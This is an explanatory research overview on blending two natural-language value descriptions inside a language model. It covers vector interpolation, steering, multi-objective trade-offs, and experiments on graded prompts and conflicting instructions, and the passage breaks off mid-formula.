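# Interpolating between natural-language value descriptions inside a language model

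## How a value description becomes vectors, and where they can be blended

Interpolation between value descriptions is a way of setting a language model's priorities partway between two texts. A value description is a text, from one sentence to a long published specification, that says what a model should care about or how it should weigh things. A language model turns every text it receives into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), which can be averaged even though the texts themselves cannot. Researchers have averaged vectors at several points inside models, mostly using descriptions of tasks, personality traits or pictures and only occasionally descriptions of values. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model then acts on a value between the two texts.

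Suppose a developer is building a writing tutor and has two candidate instructions: "Be strictly honest, even when the truth hurts" and "Put kindness first, even if some truths go unsaid." If a student hands in a weak short story, a tutor following the first would say plainly that the story fails and explain why, while a tutor following the second would praise its two good paragraphs and not mention the rest. The developer finds both too extreme and wants a tutor halfway between them, or perhaps three-tenths of the way from honesty to kindness. The two descriptions are the endpoints of the blend, and the fraction is the interpolation weight, written α. At α = 0 the model uses only the honesty description, and at α = 1 only the kindness description. The developer could write a third description instead, but interpolation lets them adjust α in small steps without finding new words for every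 setting.

### Value descriptions in practice

The companies that build language models write much longer value descriptions than the tutor's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". The current version dates from October 29, 2026. The announcement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says OpenAI rewrote it because models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

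OpenAI now organizes its Model Spec around five values, summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the rest, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Harm minimization covers firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Honesty and transparency mean that the model is truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Human agency means that the model should leave people better able to grasp their situation and make their own decisions. Care means taking account of how things stand for each person its actions affect.

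Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values are "frequently in conflict", so the Model Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. One passage he quotes deals with the kind of conflict that interpolation would address. A model that follows instructions only to the letter fails people in cases they did not foresee, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's answer is that the model should raise what the person may have overlooked, for instance that they might regret sending an angry email, and then let them choose. OpenAI reached this intermediate position by writing it out. Mowshowitz also notes that the October revision removed material on kindness and on loving humanity, which OpenAI had classed as style guidance, and he objects that these are not matters of style. Of the tutor's two endpoints,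 honesty and kindness, only honesty is named among the five values.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If a model follows each endpoint only some of the time, a blend's lapses at α = 0.5 are hard to interpret without counts of the lapses at α = 0 and α = 1.

A value description can influence a model in two ways. A developer can put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the model then converts it into vectors again on every run. Or a company can train the model to behave as described, which stores the influence in the weights, the numbers that training fixes and the model uses in every later computation.

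### From a sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a large table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) describes a text as a list of vectors, one per token, so "Be strictly honest" becomes three vectors if each word is one token. At this stage the row for "honest" is the same whether the sentence recommends honesty or forbids it.

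Context comes in through the layers, a few dozen or more in a typical model. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token position, called an activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layers as a series of additions:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

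Attention moves information between positions. For position i, the model compares a "query" vector qᵢ with a "key" vector kⱼ from each position j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The attention output at position i is a sum of vectors computed from the positions j, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ. This is how an instruction at the top of a prompt affects an answer hundreds of words later. When the tutor is about to judge the story, attention can bring in information from the positions that hold "strictly honest". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a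 nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative number with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

After the last layer the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this step as

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the activation at the last position, LN is a normalization that rescales it, and W is a matrix that produces one score per token. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A whole answer is therefore a chain of such choices, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step.

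A language model turns a value description into many vectors. A ten-token description in a forty-layer model produces ten embeddings and four hundred activation vectors, one for each token at each layer. To get a single "honesty vector", a researcher has to pick a layer and a token position, or average over several, so two researchers who choose differently are blending different vectors.

### The arithmetic of a blend

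Once there is a vector h₀ for one endpoint and a vector h₁ for the other, linear interpolation is

h(α) = (1 − α)h₀ + αh₁

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each, with h₀ = (4, 0) for honesty and h₁ = (0, 2) for kindness. At α = 0.25 the blend is (3, 0.5), and at α = 0.5 it is (2, 1). As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from h₀ to h₁. Setting α = 1.5 extrapolates beyond kindness to (−2, 3), which amplifies the difference between the endpoints instead of blending them.

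Researchers have run models on points of this kind for years to estimate how much each input word contributed to a prediction. The method of integrated gradients follows the path x̃ + α(x − x̃) from a neutral baseline input x̃ to the real input x, which is the same formula with its terms rearranged. Text is discrete, so a point on the line between two word embeddings is usually not the embedding of any word. Ferrando and colleagues mention later versions of the method that account for this.

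The formula returns a point whatever the vectors represent, but that point may be useless to the model. For example, studies of two small language models, GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, found that the activations for months lie on a circle. If January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), then the average of January and July is (0, 0), the center of the circle, which is equally far from all twelve months. A person asked for the month halfway from January to July would say April, but the formula cannot return April because it averages along a straight line instead of following the circle.

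Blending can also cause trouble when the blended vector itself is harmless, because the rest of the model is not linear. Suppose one unit in a feed-forward block subtracts 3 from the first number of its input and replaces a negative result with zero. The unit gives 1 for the honesty vector (4, 0) and 0 for the kindness vector (0, 2). For the midpoint (2, 1) it also gives 0, rather than the one half that lies midway between those outputs, so its output is the same for the halfway tutor as for the kind one. A real model has many such units with different thresholds, and the formula alone cannot show whether their effects cancel or add up.

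### Five places to make the blend

There are five points at which somebody can combine two value descriptions.

| Place | What goes into the blend | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | No vectors: a text that asks for the intermediate value | A prompt |
| The input embeddings | The token vectors of the two descriptions | A rule for pairing tokens when the texts differ in length |
| The activations | Vectors from a chosen layer and position | Access to the model's internals |
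| The output probabilities | Two next-token distributions, one per description | Two runs of the model for every token |
| The weights | Two sets of weights, each from training on one description | Two models of the same design |

The places where descriptions can be blended differ in how much of the model's computation comes after them. Blended embeddings pass through every layer, although in ordinary training on text the model received only actual rows of the embedding matrix as input. Blended activations pass through only the remaining layers. The most common variant here adds a multiple of one direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations instead of averaging two descriptions. Output probabilities are blended after the last layer, so the probability of each next token must lie between the two originals. This guarantee applies to one token at a time and is little guide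 to the model's overall behavior. For example, a tutor that is blunt with half its students and flattering with the other half (a mixture) can have the same average frankness as one that gives every student a moderately frank answer (a compromise). Blending weights changes all of the model's computations at once.

Even in the simplest case, the same endpoints and α can produce different tutors depending on where the blending happens. Suppose the model can choose only between "weak" and "promising" to describe the student's story. Under the honesty description, their scores are 4 and 0, which softmax turns into a 98% chance of "weak". Under the kindness description, both scores are 0, so the chance is 50%. Averaging the two probabilities gives a 74% chance of "weak". Averaging the final activations after normalization is equivalent to averaging the scores, which gives 2 and 0, or an 88% chance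 of "weak".

### Why anyone expects this to work

The expectation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If honesty is such a direction, moving an activation along it should make the model gradually more honest, and a point halfway along should give an intermediate degree of honesty. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the claim to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but the observation behind it is older. In word embeddings from 2013, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", suggesting a single direction from male to female. Such regularities were inconsistent from the start. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test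 but under 30% in a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the circle of months already counts against it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but holds that directions approximate some concepts well enough for their effects to grow steadily over a useful range. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The tutor's developer needs more than steady growth, which only means that turning the dial further never reduces the effect. A dial could meet that condition and still do almost nothing until 0.8, with nearly all of its effect coming after that.

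Researchers have found directions for several concepts that are close to values. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists one study that found directions for truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of the LLaMA2 model, another that found one for political perspective (liberal versus conservative) in three small models, and a third that found directions for sycophancy and refusal, among other traits, in two models. The list includes neither kindness nor the precedence of one value over another, which is what most value descriptions are about. A direction for honesty lets a researcher make a model more or less honest, but it does not show that "honesty before kindness" and "kindness before honesty" are two ends of one line.

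The survey also distinguishes between whether a concept can be read from the activations with a linear formula and whether the model uses that reading to produce its output. This distinction matters for blends because any linear measurement of h(α) must fall between the measurements at the two endpoints, even if the endpoints are vectors of random numbers. A linear probe that finds "medium honesty" in a blended activation therefore provides no evidence about the model's behavior.

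How a researcher defines a concept can determine whether they find a direction for it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The board was already in the activations, but the experimenters had first looked for it under a different description. Similarly, the developer describes the tutor's trade-off as one between honesty and kindness, but the model's directions may not match those concepts. The layer also matters. In a comparison that included sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, reading and changing these traits worked best at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming linearity needs to specify the model, layer, concept and data. Anyone reporting a successful blend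 of two value descriptions would need to specify them too.

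## What would count as an intermediate value, and how to test for it

A model running on a blend of two value descriptions can behave in at least five ways, only some of which count as acting on a value between the two. Suppose a developer gives a language model $100 to divide with a stranger. Economists call this the dictator game, and researchers have run it on language models. The model gives the stranger nothing under the description "Keep everything you receive" and $50 under "Give half of what you receive". The developer then blends the two descriptions at α = 0.5 and runs the model a hundred times.

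### Five outcomes of a blend

If the stranger gets $25 in every run, the blend is a compromise, meaning that individual actions lie between those the two endpoints call for. If the stranger gets nothing in half the runs and $50 in the others, the blend is a mixture, meaning that the model acts on one endpoint in some runs and on the other in the rest. The average gift is $25 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the spread of the gifts. The standard deviation is zero for this compromise and $25 for the mixture.

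The stranger may also get nothing in nearly every run, as if the developer had left out the second description. This is dominance, where one endpoint determines behavior and the other has little effect. A gift of $90, or a reply that repeats the word "half" until it reaches the length limit, would be an artifact, meaning behavior we wouldn't expect from either endpoint or from any sensible reading of "in between."

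A conjunction is a single response that expresses both endpoints in full. It is impossible when dividing the money, because no division gives the stranger both $0 and $50, but it is possible for the writing tutor. The tutor could tell the student plainly that the story fails and explain why, while showing obvious warmth and praising the two good paragraphs. A single scale from "honest" to "kind" can't represent that reply, so an experimenter who wants to detect conjunctions has to score honesty and kindness separately.

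Research on decisions with several goals has a formal version of the mixture. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a mixture policy as one that selects policy i from a fixed set with probability pᵢ. With two endpoints and probabilities 1 − α and α, the interpolation weight α is exactly how often the model acts on the second description, whereas under a compromise α has no ready-made meaning.

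Whether a mixture is good enough depends on how its results reach people. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish two ways of judging a system whose outcome r varies from run to run. Both use a function u that turns an outcome into a benefit for the user, and E stands for the average over runs:

benefit of the average outcome = u(E[r])

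average benefit of the outcomes = E[u(r)]

If a commuter's employer is relaxed about starting times, early days can make up for late ones and only the average trip matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each trip matters. The two formulas always rank policies the same way when u is linear, but they can rank them differently when it is not. Suppose the stranger's benefit is the square root of the money received. The compromise gives the stranger 25 in every run, for a benefit of 5. The mixture gives 0 half the time and 50 otherwise, for an average benefit of about 3.5, although the benefit of its average outcome, 25, is also 5. A student who hands in one story gets one reply, so a tutor that is blunt or flattering at random fails that student even if its replies are balanced over the whole class. Similarly, Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a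 random choice among medicines.

Some developers want a mixture. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, defines a "distributionally pluralistic" model as one that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This suits a researcher who is simulating public opinion, but Sorensen advises against it where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support. He also defines an "Overton-pluralistic" model, which includes every reasonable answer in its response. Asked whether governments should moderate social media, it would present the arguments from free speech, security and misinformation together. This resembles a conjunction, but the model reports several values without having to act on any of them.

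People who try to serve two values at once often compromise. In a 2020 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, participants chose what a speaker would say about someone's cake, poem or presentation. Some had the goal of being informative, some of being kind and some of being both. Those with both goals used more indirect speech for bad work, such as calling a terrible cake "not amazing". *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the weights that a mathematical model of polite speech assigned to these answers. One weight measures how much speakers care about the impression they give of their own priorities. The group with both goals fell between the other two on this weight, at 0.54, compared with 0.62 for the informative goal and 0.44 for the kind goal. Another weight measures how informative, as opposed to kind,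 speakers want to appear. Here the group with both goals scored 0.36, almost the same as the 0.37 for the kind goal, while the informative goal scored 0.49. Whether a researcher finds an intermediate value can therefore depend on the measure.

### Jumps that a faithful blend would make

Suppose the developer raises α in small steps and the tutor stays blunt up to 0.5, then flatters every student from there on. The blend appears to have failed, but a tutor that weighed honesty and kindness exactly as instructed could behave in the same way. Let it choose among three replies by the weighted sum (1 − α) · honesty + α · kindness:

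| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | 1 | 0 | 1 − α |
| Kind lie | 0 | 1 | α |
| Tactful truth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Whatever α is, either α or 1 − α is at least 0.5, so the tactful truth always loses. The tutor tells the blunt truth below α = 0.5 and the kind lie above it. If the tactful truth scored (0.7, 0.7) instead, its weighted sum would be 0.7 for every α, and it would win for α between 0.3 and 0.7. The tutor's priorities are the same in both cases, but it behaves differently because a better reply has become available.

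The weaker tactful truth is still a reasonable choice, since neither of the other replies beats it on both honesty and kindness. It belongs to the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on one. Maximizing a weighted sum of the goals can find only part of that front. *CRAFT* (2026), which tunes prompts for both quality and low cost, credits Das and Dennis with a 1997 proof that no choice of weights finds the parts of the front that bend inward. *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes the same problem in training language models on several goals at once, where only the endpoints of an inward-bending part achieve the highest weighted score.

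Other rules for combining goals can select a compromise. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which improves the software that surrounds AI agents, uses the Tchebycheff rule, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With an ideal of (1, 1) and α = 0.5, the blunt truth falls short by 1 on kindness, or 0.5 after weighting, and the kind lie falls short by the same amount on honesty. The tactful truth falls short by 0.6 on each, or 0.3 after weighting, so it wins. With these scores, it wins whenever α is between 0.375 and 0.625. Whether the same endpoints and α produce a jump or a compromise therefore depends on the rule, and the two value descriptions do not determine which rule is right.

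Average scores would make the tactful truth look worse than it is. Choosing between the blunt truth and the kind lie with a fair coin gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). Both numbers are higher than the tactful truth's (0.4, 0.4), even though no student receives a reply that scores (0.5, 0.5).

This arithmetic shows only that faithful weighing can produce a jump, because a language model running on blended vectors may not maximize a weighted sum. An experimenter can learn more by changing the options. If the tutor can write a reply that scores (0.7, 0.7) but still switches straight from blunt to flattering, a weighted sum does not explain the switch.

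Even if a tutor had a full range of intermediate replies, equal increases in the kindness weight α would not make it kinder by equal amounts. Suppose the best replies form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the tutor picks the one with the highest weighted sum. Its kindness score is then α / √(α² + (1 − α)²). Raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.39 to that score, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 0.05. *SURF* (2026) corrects this kind of unevenness by adjusting the weights so that the solutions cover the range of best trade-offs evenly. Hayes and colleagues warn engineers about the same effect, noting that doubling the reward for power does not necessarily double a power plant's output.

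### When "halfway" has no meaning yet

"Halfway" is ambiguous even for money, which has an obvious scale. Halfway between $0 and $50 is $25 in dollars, but if the developer means halfway in benefit to the stranger, and benefit grows with the square root of the money, it is $12.50.

Honesty and kindness have no agreed units. If a researcher scores honesty out of 10 and kindness out of 1, the better tactful truth becomes (7, 0.7), and the range of weights in which it wins moves from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.81–0.96. Vectors raise the same difficulty, since the midpoint of two vectors leans towards the longer one unless the researcher first makes them equally long. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is true. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's account, in which the seriousness of a wrong may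 be meaningful within each theory, but we do not always know how to compare it across theories.

An absolute prohibition is even harder to put on the same scale as a goal. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models includes several "hard constraints", such as never assisting in a bioweapons attack. Claude is not supposed to weigh these against other considerations, because they act "more like boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". They restrict Claude's own actions and don't give it a general duty to prevent such attacks.

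Suppose the tutor's endpoints are "Never lie" and "Make the student as happy as possible". If a lie counts as infinitely bad, the weighted sum for lying is minus infinity at every α below 1, so the tutor never lies in that range. If a lie counts as −1,000 points and makes the student 10 points happier, the tutor starts lying at α ≈ 0.99. If a lie counts as −20 points, with the same gain in happiness, the tutor starts lying at α ≈ 0.67. The instruction "Never lie" doesn't favor either number, and with any finite number the prohibition is no longer absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the things that the standard rule of maximizing expected utility may struggle to accommodate.

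The developer could instead take "halfway" to mean that the tutor never lies about the quality of the writing but may lie about small matters, or that it lies only when the truth would do serious harm. Until the developer specifies which policy they want, no behavior at α = 0.5 counts as correct.

Some philosophers think that certain values cannot be compared. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says that incommensurable items "lack a common measure" and that philosophers have used the word for a mix of loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The best-known argument for such cases uses Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any small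 improvement to the legal career would make it the better one. A small improvement does not seem to do that, so the two are not equally good.

Critics reply that we may know too little to rank the careers, or that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Chang argues instead for a fourth relation, being "on a par". On this view, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity even though neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

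A developer need not settle this dispute, but finding a midpoint requires knowing how far apart replies are as well as being able to compare them. Even a complete ranking of replies from most honest to kindest gives only their order. Sorensen acknowledges a similar limit on tests of whether a model can adopt different trade-offs. These tests need a function that combines several goals into one number, and many philosophers who believe in plural values deny that such a function exists.

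The developer can name the respect in which to compare replies, which philosophers call the covering consideration. They might ask how much each reply improves the student's next draft, or how willing it leaves the student to write another story. The two questions could have different midpoints, so the developer needs to choose one question before looking at the results.

### Seven tests

Once an experimenter has said what "halfway" means, seven tests can separate an intermediate value from results that merely resemble one.

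| Test | What a pass requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endpoints | At α = 0 and α = 1 the model follows the respective description | A blending method that breaks the model, or a description it never followed |
| Steady change | Behavior moves towards the second endpoint as α rises, without turning back | Dominance, and a midpoint that comes out right by luck |
| Single responses in between | Individual answers are intermediate as well as their average | Mixture |
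| Same trade-off across situations | A trade-off measured in some situations predicts behavior in others | Opposite habits that average out |
| Paraphrased endpoints | Blending two wordings of one value changes nothing | Effects of blending as such |
| No side effects | Qualities that neither description concerns stay the same | A change in something other than the values |
| Coherent text | The answers are fluent and on topic | Middling scores that come from nonsense |

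A gift of $25 at α = 0.5 is poor evidence of an intermediate value if the same method yields $20 at α = 0 and $30 at α = 1, since the model then hardly responds to either description. Testing for steady change requires measurements at many settings of α. The steps need not be equal, because even the ideal tutor on the quarter circle would fail that standard. A mixture can also pass this test perfectly if the share of $50 gifts rises steadily from 0 to 100% as α goes from 0 to 1.

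Such a mixture is visible only in the individual responses. Sorensen recommends comparing whole distributions of answers for the related purpose of finding out which group of people a model most resembles. The experimenter also has to sample the model's words according to their probabilities. If the most probable option is always taken, a mixture of 51% and 49% produces the same gift every time and looks as if one value dominates. For longer answers, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a single response. A tutor that alternates between harsh and flattering sentences gets a moderate score for the whole reply, even though none of its sentences is moderate.

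An average can conceal opposite habits, even in a perfectly predictable model. For instance, a model might always keep everything when the other party is a company and always give half when the other party is a child. A fitted trade-off should therefore also predict answers in situations it was not fitted to. Murthy and colleagues ran this kind of check on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, using ordinary prompts without blending vectors. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The models had to pick one of eight phrases by letter, which makes answers easy to score but limits the intermediate answers a model can give and doesn't show whether it could still write a coherent paragraph.

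Blending two paraphrases of the same value is a control for the blending method. Suppose the developer blends "Give half of what you receive" with "Split whatever you get equally". Each description alone leads the model to give $50 out of $100, so the blend should too. If the model gives $25 instead, blending itself reduces the gift, and a $25 gift from a blend of "keep everything" and "give half" would not be evidence of a compromise.

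*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure of side effects that can be adapted to blends. It treats a text as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable qualities, and splits the error of a rewrite into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it. Suppose a reply starts at 0.2 for kindness and 0.2 for length, and the developer asks for a kindness of 0.6 at the same length. The model produces a reply at 0.5 for kindness and 0.4 for length. Kindness rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36. The side-effect score is the unrequested change in length, 0.2, divided by this total, or about 0.55.

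Chang and colleagues applied the measure to requests for changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest side effects of the Llama models, but its median score was still 0.718. These were ordinary written requests about style, not values. If side effects of that size also occur with value descriptions, a blend will inherit some from its endpoints, so the experimenter should compare its score with those of both endpoints instead of expecting zero.

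Chang and colleagues also removed refusals, endless repetition and rewrites unrelated to the source before scoring. They rejected at most six outputs (about 0.29%) in any of their main tests, so the filtering hardly mattered. Blending can push a model much further from its normal operation. If half the answers at α = 0.5 are gibberish and are discarded, the rest could still look sensible, so the experimenter needs to report how many were discarded at each α.

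## Asking for the intermediate value in words

The tutor's developer can ask for a compromise in plain English without changing any vectors. They can add a word of degree to one description ("be fairly kind"), give it a number ("kindness: 5 out of 10"), or put both descriptions in the prompt and let the model reconcile them. Blending inside the model is worth the extra work only if it improves on these methods, for instance by offering finer or more predictable steps.

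### Grading a trait with adjectives and numbers

The most thorough early test of graded wording used personality traits rather than values. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for nine levels of each of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They started from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" for low extraversion and "talkative" for high, and graded them with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". If level 1 is α = 0 and level 9 is α = 1, each step up adds 0.125 to α. Under each prompt, the models rated 300 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", from 1 to 5.

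In eleven of the twelve models, scores followed the requested levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The larger models also used most of the scale. From the lowest requested level to the highest, the median scores of Google's Flan-PaLM 540B rose by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, compared with 0.78 for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct.

A rank correlation measures only whether scores rise in the right order. A model that scored 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 at the nine levels would have a correlation of 1, although it jumps from one extreme to the other between levels 5 and 6. A score of 3 is also an average over many statements, so it could come from a compromise on each statement or from a mixture of high and low scores.

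The prompts affected the models' writing as well as their questionnaire answers. Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the models write social media posts at all nine levels, and a separate tool rated the personality in the posts. The average rank correlation between requested level and rating ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across models.

Control weakened when one prompt set all five traits to extremes at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest when the prompt mentioned only agreeableness, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt set the other four traits too. Larger models kept more of their range, but control weakened to some degree in every model. Published value descriptions nearly always name several values, so the five-trait test is closer to the developer's situation.

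A prompt can also give the intermediate value as a number instead of an adjective. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) varied one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 and held the other four at 50. They measured how closely the questionnaire scores of three open models followed a straight line, where 1 is a perfect rising line. Most results were above 0.85. The main exception was Llama 3 8B, which on one questionnaire got −0.235 for openness with a short prompt and 0.032 for conscientiousness with a more detailed one.

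Scores can change linearly with the numbers in the prompt and still be far from those numbers. Cho and Cheong also measured the traits of 17 graduate students and put the results into prompts to see whether a model could take on a particular person's profile. The typical error was about 1.8, compared with about 2.0 for randomly generated traits. In most settings, the models matched the requested levels best on a scale that ran to 10, rather than on finer scales that ran to 25, 50 or 100. Chang and colleagues found that giving models a 1–10 scale only slightly reduced their errors in adjusting a text's style.

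When Cho and Cheong asked an older model, Alpaca 7B, for neuroticism of 100 out of 100, it scored between 2.60 and 2.73 on a five-point scale, lower than the 3.01 it scored without any personality prompt. They suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. Whatever the cause, asking a model for an intermediate level of neuroticism means little if asking for the maximum lowers its score.

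### What the middle of a scale means

Some researchers describe the middle step in words. *SAC* (2025) supplies separate adjectives for each of five intensity levels. *Who are you?* (2026) uses five phrases that run from "gloomy" through "neither gloomy nor cheerful" to "cheerful". This works for opposites, where the middle is the absence of both. Honesty and kindness are not opposites, and the developer doesn't want a tutor that is neither honest nor kind. The developer would have to grade each value separately, or grade the priority of one over the other, which the personality experiments did not test.

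A middling score can also mean that the request had no effect. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), models took a personality test under a prompt for a high level of a trait, a prompt for a low level, and no trait prompt. For every trait, the score without a trait prompt fell between the other two. A request for a medium level that had no effect would therefore appear to have worked. The paper says the ordering establishes "legibility, not fidelity", meaning that the models recognize the trait word and adjust their answers, which they can do without having the trait.

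Questionnaire scores are also unstable. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or reordering the answer options, significantly changes a model's trait scores. If these shifts are as large as the gap between two neighboring levels, testing only one wording of each level cannot show whether the levels differ.

In some tasks, models give few middle answers. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated the mood of urban scenes on a five-step scale while playing different people. With personas, 77.8% of the ratings were at the two extremes, compared with 35.3% of human ratings. Without personas the share was 65–66%, so the models already favored extremes and the personas made this worse. The personas described people, not degrees of a value, but the result suggests that giving a model a persona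 may not produce moderate judgments.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) scores how strongly a response expresses a value by ranking it against a database of texts of known intensity, so it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. Tests on ten models, using four theories of human values, showed asymmetries in how well the models could be steered. The same size of change in an instruction may therefore have different effects depending on the value and the direction of the change.

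### When a degree word has to become an action

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten degree words on a task with a numerical result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was told that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, or "considerably" more, and so on, and then set the share of their time that goes to it. Tabach ran each word thirty times, with sampling randomness set to its minimum.

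The ten words produced only five median settings. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" led to 50%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as an instruction to be moderate. The stronger words led to 60%, 65% or 70%. Tabach did not test the instruction without a degree word, so 50% may be the model's response to any request for more.

When the prompt stated the starting point, the effect of a word also depended on it. From 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to settings about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. From 89%, "moderately" and the weaker words produced small increases in every run, while "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change. The model's output usually gave the reason that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Drastically" usually raised the share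 to about 91%, apparently because the model treated it as meaning "as much as possible".

These results fail the test of steady change, since replacing "moderately" with the stronger "considerably" turned a small increase into none. They come from one model and one task, and Tabach did not compare the model with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same instruction. The developer should still expect the effect of "slightly kinder" to depend on how kind the reply would have been without it.

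In all ten of Tabach's control runs, the model set the exact percentage the prompt named. Giving a number solves the problem only when the action itself has units. "Spend 40% of the time on innovation" names an action, but "be 40% kind" leaves the model to infer what a 40% kind reply would contain.

### Two instructions in one prompt

Putting both descriptions in the prompt avoids degree words, but then the model has to settle the conflict between them. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, studied simple conflicts that a computer can score. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50. They wrote each combination two ways, giving priority to a different instruction each time, which made 1,200 prompts. They put the priority instruction in the system message, which normally holds a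 developer's standing instructions, and the other in the user's message.

The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction with priority. The first column of results is the average for single instructions without a conflict. For the last column, the prompt labeled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which to follow if they clashed.

| Model | No conflict | Priority by position | Priority by label |
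|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

The models could follow each kind of instruction, but position alone rarely determined which one they followed. Labels and an explicit ranking helped far more. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the gap between the last two columns is a reason for the developer to state which value takes priority instead of relying on each description's position in the prompt.

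Mentioning two instructions equally did not give them equal influence. Geng and colleagues put both in the user's message with no stated priority, averaged over the two orders, and calculated

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

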